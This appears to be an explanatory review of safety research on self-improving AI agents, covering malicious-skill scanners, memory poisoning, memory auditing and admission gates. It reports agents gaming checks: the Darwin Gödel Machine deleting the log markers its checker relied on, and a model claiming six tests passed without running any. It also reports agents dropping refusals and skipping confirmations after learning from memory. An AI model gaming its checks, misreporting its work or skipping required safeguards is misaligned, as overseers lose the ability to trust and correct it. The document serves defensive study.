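An agent that can edit its own code may also edit the parts that an auditor relies on. The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, whose model stays fixed. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, 80 steps raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

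Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault. With very long inputs, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever it really called a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2, with up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool calls and up to 1 for using a real tool every time.

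In a run of 150 steps, version 114 got a perfect score after two changes to the original agent. The second change removed the lines that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to touch them. This left the checker with nothing to detect, but the original fault was still there. Version 96 scored lower, at 1.67, but partly fixed the fault without gaming the check.

Anyone who chose an agent by score would have picked the wrong one. The archive stores every version with its parent and the exact code change, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit that produced it. But a comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format", and a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it as tidying up.

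The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they saw more gaming when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions wasn't enough to prevent gaming, because the check depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. A safer design would record tool calls in a part of the harness that the agent can't edit.

Later systems make this kind of record harder to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. An auditor would need the code that was running at each step, since it may differ from the code at the start of the task.

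### What skill scanners check

Developers who install skills from public marketplaces rarely have time to read them all, and several companies offer automatic scanners. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* checks skills without running them. It looks for 64 patterns in 16 categories, including instructions to ignore safety rules, code that sends credentials over the network, dependencies with known security flaws, and scripts that exceed their declared permissions. An optional second stage uses a language model to judge context and to check whether a tool's description matches its code.

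These patterns often occur in harmless skills. A scanner might flag `restore_numlib` because it runs commands, but it would flag the corrected version for the same reason. *SkillGate* (2026) attributes many false alarms to benign text that uses security vocabulary. In its tests, one scanner's best static setting flagged 261 of 1,500 benign files.

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a similar experience at Workloft, a small firm that ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 of its own skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The firm reviewed 276 findings rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate and 269 were false alarms, some of them caused by security scripts that contained the patterns they were meant to block. The firm then planted ten malicious skills, and a rule that blocked any skill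 with a high or critical finding stopped nine. SkillSpector's default verdict, which adds up points for each finding, would have let four through.

### Measured detection rates

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated most of the malicious skills and kept only those that misbehaved when an agent ran them in a sandbox (an isolated environment). The table shows six of the 12 configurations they tested.

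| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (%) | Benign skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6 | 9.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6 | 15.5 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7 | 36.6 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4 | 23.4 |

Scanners that rely on rules or known signatures miss most attacks because the harmful step often looks like an ordinary requirement of the skill. Scanners that use a language model catch far more, but they also flag legitimate skills that install software or request an access token. Guo and colleagues argue that a malicious skill is usually malicious because its advertised purpose doesn't justify its actions, and no single line of code shows this mismatch.

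Running the skill gives better evidence. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave the same system of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Some of this evidence came from a sandbox, where an agent tried out the safe parts of each skill and recorded any action it had to block.

| Evidence | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
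|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. Rule matches alone made the models flag so few skills that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. On the same 140 skills, Cisco's scanner in its default mode flagged 73 of the malicious ones, but also 33 of the 60 benign ones.

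*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the best rates. Its scanner first works out from a skill's description what the skill should be allowed to do. It then runs the same task four times, with and without the skill, in an ordinary environment and in one that also contains a decoy, such as a fake credential that the task doesn't need. It reports a violation only if an action was completed, occurred only with the skill, can be traced to the skill's files and goes beyond the advertised purpose. Requiring the action to be traceable to the files should reduce the risk of blaming the skill for a chance difference between runs.

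In its developers' own tests, SkillSentry flagged 96.1% of malicious skills and 4.2% of benign ones on the SkillTrustBench benchmark, and 94.7% and 2.3% on MalSkillBench. Skill Vetter, a simpler scanner, did about as well on MalSkillBench, with 98.7% and 3.9%, but it flagged 49.5% of the benign skills on SkillTrustBench.

### Why the rates don't transfer

A scanner's results depend heavily on the skills in the test. VirusTotal flagged 21.6% of all malicious skills in MalSkillBench but 87.9% of the 703 that came from public sources. Most of those 703 used the same kind of attack, and two accounts published 81% of them.

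Scanners can score especially well on their developers' own benchmarks. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but acknowledges that these were all generated for the test and that real skills would be harder. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and tested three existing scanners on them. The settings that rarely flagged benign skills caught only a small share of the malicious ones, and the more sensitive scanner raised many false alarms. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced SkillTrustBench, reports that AI-Infra-Guard scored above 0.98 on it with the strongest models, using a version of F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Guo and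 colleagues measured an F1 of 0.856 for the same scanner with a smaller model and different skills.

Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers to recognise malicious skills. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from sources it hadn't seen in training, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. None of the detectors they tested combined a high detection rate with few false alarms on unfamiliar sources.

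Scanners also disagree with one another. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace and found only 33 that all five flagged.

Even a good scanner will produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. If q is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of benign skills it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

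P = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

Guo and colleagues report that the security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one marketplace. If each was in a different skill, 1.9% of the skills were malicious. At the detection and false-alarm rates it had on SkillTrustBench, the scanner SkillSentry would correctly flag about 73 of these skills and wrongly flag about 162 harmless ones, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct. On the benchmark, 96% of its alarms were correct because malicious skills were far more common there.

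A scanner alarm is a reason for someone to read the skill and test it in a restricted environment, but a clean result doesn't prove that the skill is safe. Even a correct result applies only to the version scanned, because a skill can change after it is approved. A security vendor demonstrated this in a test reported by Constantin (2026) in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

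## Finding stored experience that makes an agent unsafe

A skill scanner works by finding suspicious content, such as a command that sends a password over the network. Records of past work can make an agent unsafe even if they contain nothing suspicious.

Suppose a shop's customer service agent logs each conversation, with the action it took and the customer's rating. One customer's parcel is late, the agent refunds the order, and the customer rates it 100 out of 100. Another receives an item in the wrong colour, gets a refund and gives 95. A third has a discount code that doesn't work, and gives 5 after the agent explains that the code expired last week. A reviewer could approve each entry, since the decisions were defensible and the records are accurate. But together the entries suggest that refunds earn high ratings and explanations earn low ones. When the next customer asks about the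 exchange policy, the agent issues a refund the customer didn't request.

Shao and colleagues put entries like these in a test agent's memory, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded this way. It justified the refund by citing the success rates in the memory, which were 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explanations of policy. The agent's instructions defined success as a rating of at least 90, so the memory gave it a shortcut to a goal already in its prompt.

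An attentive reviewer could have noticed the problem from the entry recording an earlier refund to a customer who had only asked about returns, or from the list of success rates, which showed the pattern directly. If a memory store has no such list, the auditor can make one by tallying customers' ratings of each action, regardless of what they had asked for.

### Accurate entries that mislead

A memory can also mislead because of what it omits. In another of Shao and colleagues' cases, a medical agent's memory recorded high ratings for reassurance and low ones for hospital visits that proved unnecessary. Such ratings leave out patients who died after false reassurance, since they could not give one. When a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and steady breathing. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a similar pattern, "success-only recall", in which memories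 record the gains from risky investments but none of the losses.

Merging two entries can also cause harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two authorised emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment and the other about one of £25,000. A model summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which neither email supports.

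Even a single note that was harmless in its original context can make an agent act unsafely in another. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this, and the researchers loaded the notes in new sessions with high-stakes tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a required check in under 1% of runs without memory and in 66% to 81% of runs with the notes, depending on the type of task.

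A model judge rated most of these notes, 93% of 599, as broader than the user's instruction. But these ratings didn't consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions. Full transcripts of the original sessions kept all the context, yet they also made agents less careful. Liang and colleagues conclude that checking the text of notes isn't enough.

### Refusals before and after learning

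Shao and colleagues also measured how learning affects a coding agent's response to harmful requests. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the strategies. They also tried adding a warning that told the agent to treat memories as reference material and decide independently.

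| Measure (%) | No memory | After three rounds | After three rounds, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Attack success (harmful requests fulfilled) | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Software problems solved | 46.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The strategies made the agent better at its job, but its refusals fell by almost half, from 159 to 87, and the number of requests it fulfilled rose from one to 33. With the strategies, it neither refused nor fully fulfilled the other 40 requests, for instance because the code was incomplete.

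The two conditions differed in more than the strategies. The prompt with memory was much longer, and it encouraged the agent to learn from past successes. Running the same prompt with irrelevant strategies would show how much of the drop came from the content of the original ones. However, the drop does not seem limited to one model or memory system. When Qwen2.5-72B used a different kind of memory, built up from Python exercises, the share of requests it refused fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

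### Forty cases in four fields

The refund and gunshot examples come from a test with ten cases in each of four fields: sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a new request and three successful and three failed past interactions, which the researchers had written by hand. A model and a human each judged whether the memory had led the agent to act against the interests of the user or the business. They disagreed on at most two of the 40 cases for any model tested.

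None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without memory, but with memory the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. In the one run with published counts, unsafe responses ranged from 14 of the 40 cases (35%) for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper lists GPT-5 among the models that acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases, but that figure fits the average across models, not GPT-5's own result.

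Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models for version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the published results. The first column of figures uses the only run with published counts.

| Field | Shao and colleagues, with memory | Liu and colleagues, no memory | Liu and colleagues, with memory | Liu and colleagues, with memory and a warning |
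|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 90 | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 71 | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 31 | 1 | 32 | 24 |
| All | 68 | 13 | 66 | 53 |

The two studies largely agree. In both, memory made most models much less safe, and the fields came in the same order. Shao and colleagues suggest that finance and medicine did better because requests involving crime or danger to life are more likely to trigger a model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sent a gunshot victim to the emergency room despite the low ratings for doing so. The studies aren't independent, though, because they share several authors and the second follows the first one's design.

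In Liu and colleagues' results, models were already unsafe in about half of the sales cases without memory, so memory accounts for only 33 of the 81 percentage points there. The effect is common but not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, while its predecessor gave 23 in 40.

Accumulated text can even make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the files containing their core instructions. They gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and ran 30 simulated attacks on each. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120. Many popular posts on Moltbook were about security, which may explain the improvement.

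### A sudden change in a simulation

To see how such a habit develops, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on the same ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

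This is plausible, but the logs show only that the refund came first. Deleting that entry and repeating the test would have given better evidence. The ratings may also have been unrealistic. The rating prompt printed in the appendix, for a sales scenario, instructs the simulated customer to give high marks only if the salesperson lies. The simulation shows that an agent can learn a harmful rule quickly, but it doesn't measure how often real customers would teach an agent such a rule.

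### Warnings in the prompt

Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material reduced the average unsafe rate in both studies but left it above 50%. The rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4% in Shao and colleagues' test and from 66% to 53% in Liu and colleagues'. With this warning, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales fell from ten cases to none, but it remained unsafe in all ten customer service cases. Two other models did slightly worse in sales, with two more unsafe cases each. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but it leaves the entries that cause the unsafe behaviour in the store.

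### A safety test with the memory full, empty and partly removed

To find those entries, an auditor can run one fixed safety test on different versions of the memory:

1. Copy the store and make the copy read-only, so that the test doesn't add new entries.
2. Choose a fixed set of requests. Include harmful requests, harmless ones that might tempt the agent into a bad shortcut, and routine tasks that would reveal a loss of ability.
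3. Run the set several times with an empty memory.
4. Run it several times with the full memory.
5. If the agent is less safe with the full memory, remove part of it and run the set again.

If H(S) is the share of unsafe responses when the memory contains only the entries in S, then the contribution of the whole memory M is

H(M) − H(∅)

where ∅ is the empty memory. Without the empty run, an auditor of Liu and colleagues' sales agents would have blamed memory for the whole 81%.

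The requests have to stay the same because an agent's work can become riskier over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on messages sent at the energy company Enron before its collapse. Violations accumulated with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

They therefore tested copies of the memory from different dates with the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent responded safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved entry. On two sets of artificial office tasks, such violations generally became more common as memory grew. The rate reached 30–50% for some systems that searched the agent's whole history, but mostly stayed at 10–20% for one that favoured recent entries. The researchers had picked requests that had already caused problems in a pilot run, so rates in everyday use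 would be lower.

Dated copies of the memory can also speed up the search. If the service agent passes the test with its memory from round 50 but fails with its memory from round 60, the auditor can start with the entries from those ten rounds.

The auditor has to remove the refund conversations and anything derived from them, such as the list that shows a 99.5% success rate for refunds. Unlike in a test of a single lesson, the harness should repeat its search after each removal, because the auditor wants to know how the agent will behave after the deletion, including the effect of any entry retrieved as a replacement.

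### Halving the memory

Suppose the service agent has 16 notes, and note 11 recommends a refund whenever a customer contacts the shop. The auditor sends 20 questions about shop policy, none of which calls for a refund.

| Notes in memory | Unrequested refunds, of 20 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The agent behaves well without notes |
| 1–16 | 15 | The notes cause refunds |
| 1–8 | 0 | The cause is in 9–16 |
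| 9–12 | 16 | The cause is in 9–12 |
| 9–10 | 0 | The cause is in 11–12 |
| 11 | 15 | Note 11 is sufficient |
| All except 11 | 0 | Removing note 11 solves the problem |

Each step halves the number of suspect notes, so 16 notes take four steps and 1,000 take about ten. The last row is a separate check on the result.

Rare harms take more runs to detect. If note 11 caused a refund only 5% of the time, 20 runs would show no refunds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the auditor could easily discard the half containing note 11.

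### Entries that act together

Halving fails if the agent misbehaves only when two notes are present together. Suppose note 3 is a record that customers who get refunds give ratings above 95, and note 11 is an instruction to aim for at least 90 in every conversation. The agent gives refunds only when it has both notes.

The auditor tests notes 1–8, sees no refunds and concludes that the cause is in 9–16. Notes 9–12 also cause no refunds, so the auditor moves on to 13–16. Notes 13–14 cause none either, nor does note 15, so the auditor blames note 16, which is about opening hours. In the final check, the auditor removes only note 16 and discovers the mistake, because the agent still issues refunds.

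Testing both halves at the first step would have exposed the problem sooner. If the full memory causes refunds and neither half does, the cause must be a combination that the split has separated. The auditor can then remove smaller groups from the full memory, a method that software testers call delta debugging:

1. Remove notes 5–8. The refunds continue, so leave these notes out.
2. Remove notes 13–16 as well. The refunds continue, so leave these out too.
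3. Remove notes 1–4. The refunds stop, so put them back. The same happens with notes 9–12.
4. Try smaller groups within the eight remaining notes. Notes 1–2, 9–10, 4 and 12 all turn out to be unnecessary.
5. Only notes 3 and 11 are left, and removing either one stops the refunds.

The opposite problem arises when either of two notes is enough to cause the behaviour. If notes 3 and 11 both recommend refunds, removing either one changes nothing because the other still has its effect. An auditor who removed notes one at a time would miss both. Halving would find one, and the final check would show that another remained. The auditor should then leave out the first note and search again.

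Sometimes unsafe behaviour comes from many stored entries rather than a few. For example, an agent may have learned its preference for refunds from hundreds of ratings, none of which matters much by itself. The auditor can then remove entries by category, such as all those about refunds that customers hadn't requested, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Deliberately planted entries

Attackers can also deliberately place misleading entries in an agent's memory. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that such entries, though benign-looking, raised the average success rate of attacks from 3.9% without memory to about 18–25%. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that corrupted feedback during prompt optimisation can also make the resulting prompt less safe.

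Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, developed a method for finding planted entries after an agent has done something harmful. It gives each entry two scores. The first measures causal influence by repeating the harmful event without the entry:

C(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here q is the request, y is the agent's original response, and y₋ₘ is its response when memory m is missing. The function h is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A memory therefore scores 1 for an event if removing it prevents the harm. The program adds up each memory's scores over all the harmful events.

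The second score measures how badly an entry fits with similar ones:

A(m) = Σ w(m, m′) sim(m, m′)

The sum runs over the entries m′ that are closest in meaning to m. Here sim measures how similar two entries are, and w measures how far they contradict each other, as judged by a small language model. An entry scores highly if it contradicts many others on the same subject. The score can expose a planted entry even if removing that entry alone would not prevent the harm.

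The program puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

D(m) = 0.6 C(m) + 0.4 A(m)

It then deletes the entries with the highest combined scores. It ranks all entries before deleting any, so an early deletion can't affect later scores.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on question answering, where planted entries made up 20% of the memory, and on online shopping, where they made up 15%. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

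| Task and model | Before | Influence score only | Contradiction score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

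Deleting the same number of entries at random left attack success at 49% or more, so the choice of entries clearly mattered.

These results are probably better than an auditor could expect in practice. The function h detected the exact wrong outcome that the planted entries were meant to produce, whereas an auditor investigating a real incident may not know what to look for. The method also worked less well with other weights. With 0.8 on the influence score instead of 0.6, 19–40% of attacks still succeeded, and with 0.4, 24–36% did. Tan and colleagues seem to have chosen the weight using the same tasks on which they report their results. The paper also gives two different figures for DeepSeek on questions with 20% planted entries, 10% in the main results and 0% in a later comparison. Because the tests cover only tasks under attack, they don't show whether the deletions harmed the agent's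 other work.

The method stops working when too many entries are planted. With 25% of the memory planted, between 40% and 70% of attacks on question answering succeeded after the audit. With 24% planted, 80% or more of attacks on shopping succeeded. Each planted entry gets a low influence score because removing it leaves others that support the same harmful response. Planted entries also agree with one another, which makes them look less out of place. In this case, Tan and colleagues recommend restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store.

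## Admitting, correcting and removing stored behaviour

Cleaning a whole store after an incident is slow and also throws away good lessons. A developer can avoid some of this cleanup with an admission gate, a test that each new item must pass before the harness stores it. Gates test different things, so a lesson can pass one and fail another. The coding agent's overbroad lesson, "Never upgrade numerical packages, because new versions break charts", is a useful test case for comparing them.

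### What an admission gate can test

A gate can test whether a lesson works on tasks other than the one it came from. *When Should Agents Remember?* describes a "falsification gate" that treats each lesson as a hypothesis with a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect, and a program that checks the outcome. In its example, the precondition is a request for a round-trip flight, and the new behaviour is to fill in both dates before searching. The harness applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks. Eight tasks fit the precondition, so the lesson should help. Another 16 try to break it, for instance by resembling the original task but falling outside the precondition. The last 16 are tasks the agent can already do. The harness stores the lesson if

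G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

where G is the average gain in score on the eight tasks, P is the share of the tasks designed to break the lesson on which it does harm or lacks its expected effect, and D is the average loss on the tasks the agent could already do. If a lesson helps but fails under some recognisable condition, the harness narrows the precondition once and repeats the test. The package lesson would fail as soon as one of the tasks was a project whose charts need version 2.

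Another kind of gate reviews the existing evidence without running anything new. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls its method "execute-distill-verify". Two different models each attempt a task twice, and a third compares the four logs and proposes lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the harness stores it only if both approve. The method targets what the paper calls the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then defends it in its own reflection. For example, an agent tries to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, and stores the advice to reorder the steps and try again. In the package example, reviewers could reject the lesson as too general for the logs, but they wouldn't try version 2 in another project.

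A gate can also go back to the decision that a lesson came from. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, built a system called Anchor that gives the model the same input with and without the lesson and compares the probabilities of the possible actions, P′ and P. It measures the size of the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

M = ½ KL(P ‖ P̄) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ P̄)

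where P̄ is the average of P and P′, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured in bits, M lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coding agent would choose version 2 with a probability of 70% without the lesson and 5% with it, and otherwise choose version 1. M is then 0.37, well above Anchor's threshold of 0.12 for lessons from mistakes. Anchor also checks the direction of the change. A lesson from a mistake must make that action less likely or make the model prefer another, and a lesson from a success must make the successful action more likely. The package lesson passes both checks, because at this one decision it gives the same advice as a correct lesson would.

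*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes testing each new skill before adding it to a graph that records which skills can be combined. A separate program replays the skill on tasks it didn't come from, checks its inputs and outputs against a declared format, and varies the conditions slightly. The program saves the results with its own version and a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The agent must not be able to write to the test program or the saved evidence, because agents can cheat their tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, got a perfect score by deleting the markers that its checker relied on.

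| Gate | New tasks run | Evidence behind each stored item | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification gate | Up to 40 per lesson | Test tasks, changes in score, later failures | Experiment |
| Execute-distill-verify | None after the four attempts | Four logs and two votes | Experiment |
| Anchor | None; it replays one decision | Source task and state, change in probabilities | Experiment |
| Audited skill graph | Held-out tasks for each skill | Test results, versions and hashes | Proposal with a small prototype |

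### How well the gates worked

In one run, the falsification gate stored 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on their intended tasks but had failed, on average, on 22.8% of the tasks designed to break them. A gate that tested only whether a lesson helped would have stored these too. Removing the tasks designed to break lessons raised the share of stored lessons that did harm from 3.6% to 10.6%. It had a smaller effect on the agent's success rate on WebArena, which fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the gate with a language model's judgement lowered the success rate to 36.7%.

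A lesson can meet the 5% limit in a single run of 16 tasks and still have a much higher failure rate. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so the lesson has to pass every task, but a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still pass 16 randomly chosen tasks about once in 20 attempts. It takes 59 tasks without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. The gate also needs tasks that a program can score, which is easy for package versions and much harder for the tone of a reply to a customer.

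Zhu and colleagues tested their two reviewers on a pool of lessons of which 80% were correct. Together, the reviewers approved 68% of the pool, and 96.5% of the approved lessons were correct. They rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Individually, one reviewer accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. The share that both accepted was 12%, close to the roughly 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Using two different models therefore seems to have helped here, although reviewers could share more of their mistakes on other tasks.

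Human annotators also checked stored lessons from a set of shop tasks and found that 5% of those that had passed the review step defended a mistake from the original episode, compared with 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model. The numbers of lessons checked aren't given, so it's unclear how precise these percentages are. The review step by itself raised success on the shop tasks only from 87.1% to 88.6%.

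Anchor produced larger gains. With Qwen3.5-27B, an agent that stored every lesson completed 295 of 402 household tasks. Storing only lessons that changed the probabilities enough raised this to 301, and adding the check on direction raised it to 387, with 41% fewer lessons than the unfiltered store. Checking the direction of a lesson's influence therefore helped far more than checking its size. Most of the 2,785 candidate lessons that Yin and colleagues examined barely changed the model's choice, which fits the earlier evidence that agents often make little use of lessons.

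Anchor needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. On household tasks, it also scored only the first token of each action, usually the verb. Scoring only the first token would miss the coding agent's problem, since the commands for version 1 and version 2 both begin with "pip install". Anchor also relies on a model to label actions as mistakes afterwards, so a wrong label could make it store the wrong lesson.

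Huang and Huang published no comparable results. Their prototype handles simple tasks with exact answers, and the paper sets out a plan for evaluating the full system.

### Correcting an item already in the store

Even a lesson that was true when the harness stored it can become false. Suppose the charting library now supports version 2 of the numerical package. The team has updated the lock file and the installation workflow, and the new charts need version 2, but the agent still installs version 1. The version-checking script exists, but it runs only when the model decides to call it. An auditor can correct the fault in seven steps:

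1. Reproduce the fault. Copy the project and the store, fix the model version, and repeat the request 20 times.
2. Find the item responsible. Two items mention version 1, the one-line summary in the standing prompt and the note from the first failure. Remove each one separately, then both together.
3. Choose the kind of fix. If the text is wrong or lacks a condition, edit it. If the text is right but reaches the model on the wrong tasks, or never reaches it, change the retrieval. If the mistake must never happen, add a check that blocks it.
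4. Withdraw everything derived from the faulty items, and rebuild what the agent still needs.
5. Rerun the failing request, including in other wordings.
6. Run regression tests on tasks the agent could already do, such as an older project that still needs version 1.
7. Keep the old version with the date, the reason for the change and the test results, in a place that retrieval doesn't search.

The table gives invented results for 20 runs on each project.

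| Stored material | Correct installations, current project (needs version 2) | Correct installations, older project (needs version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 20 |
| Note removed | 2 | 20 |
| Summary removed | 8 | 19 |
| Both removed | 20 | 3 |
| Both rewritten to refer to the lock file | 19 | 19 |
| Both rewritten, and the script runs before every installation | 20 | 20 |

Either item can cause the fault on its own, so removing only one helps only partly. Removing both returns the agent to its original mistake of installing the newest release of everything. The failing request then succeeds, but only because the newest release happens to be right for the current project. An auditor who reran only that request would approve the fix and break the older project.

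The better fix is to rewrite both items. The summary becomes "Install the versions listed in the project's lock file." The note becomes "Version 2 broke the charts until the charting library added support for it. Check the lock file." Running the script as a hook before every installation then catches the occasional run in which the model does not follow the text.

Zhu and colleagues found some experimental evidence for correcting a lesson instead of deleting it. They selected cases in which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, and ran the agent 60 times with each version of the memory. The mistake recurred in 30 runs with the original lesson, 18 with the lesson removed and 12 with it corrected. The agent completed the task in 24, 33 and 39 runs respectively. Correcting the lesson clearly worked better than leaving it alone, but the advantage over removal is small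 enough to be due to chance.

### Withdrawing derived copies

If the auditor repairs derived items one at a time in the fourth step, the agent may act on one that is not yet repaired. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first withdraws everything derived from a faulty source. It then rebuilds items from sources that are still valid, tests them, and returns an item to use only if it passes and any repaired items it depends on are also back in use.

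Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so MemoRepair looks for the set of items that maximises

Σ (w_i − λc_i) x_i, with x_i ≤ x_j whenever item i needs item j

Here x_i is 1 if the system rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, w_i is the item's value, c_i measures the resources needed to rebuild it, and λ sets how much those resources matter. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding, say, the coding agent's prompt summary without the workflow it summarises.

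Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after someone deleted or corrected a source or changed a tool's interface. MemoRepair left none, but its design ensures this whenever it has a complete record of which items came from which others. The experiments assumed such a record, which many real stores lack.

How much the system could rebuild is more informative. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, trying to rebuild every possible item restored 48.8% of the candidates after a correction and 24.6% after a deletion. MemoRepair restored over 90% as many for 57–66% of the cost. On a second benchmark, only 5.5% of the candidates could be restored after a deletion, because most needed the deleted source. Developers who delete a source should therefore expect the agent to lose much of what it had built on that source.

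### Three optimisers and a no-regression rule

A prompt optimiser also rewrites stored behaviour, and a team may rerun it whenever new failures come in. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether later changes build on earlier ones or undo them. They had three optimisers improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 200 runs each. They tested the improved agents on those tasks and ten new ones, then gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22 tasks and tested again.

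GEPA could change only the prompt, and Meta Harness changed the harness's code. RELAI-VCL could change either, along with tools, memory and skills. It was also the only one with a no-regression rule inside its search. The rule rejects any change that makes the agent worse at a task it could already do, however much the change helps elsewhere. If A is the current agent, A′ the proposed one, and s(A, t) the score on task t, a strict version accepts A′ only if it improves on the new tasks and

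s(A′, t) ≥ s(A, t) for every task t that A could already do

GEPA, by contrast, picks its final prompt by average score, so a gain on one task can make up for a loss on another.

Each agent attempted every task twice, which gives 24 trials on the 12 tasks and 44 on all 22. The published percentages match whole numbers of successful trials:

| Agent | 12 tasks, after round one (of 24) | 22 tasks, after round one (of 44) | 22 tasks, after round two (of 44) |
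|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 (62.5%) | 25 (56.8%) | 25 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 24 (54.5%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Meta Harness | 16 (66.7%) | 30 (68.2%) | 26 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 (79.2%) | 32 (72.7%) | 34 (77.3%) |

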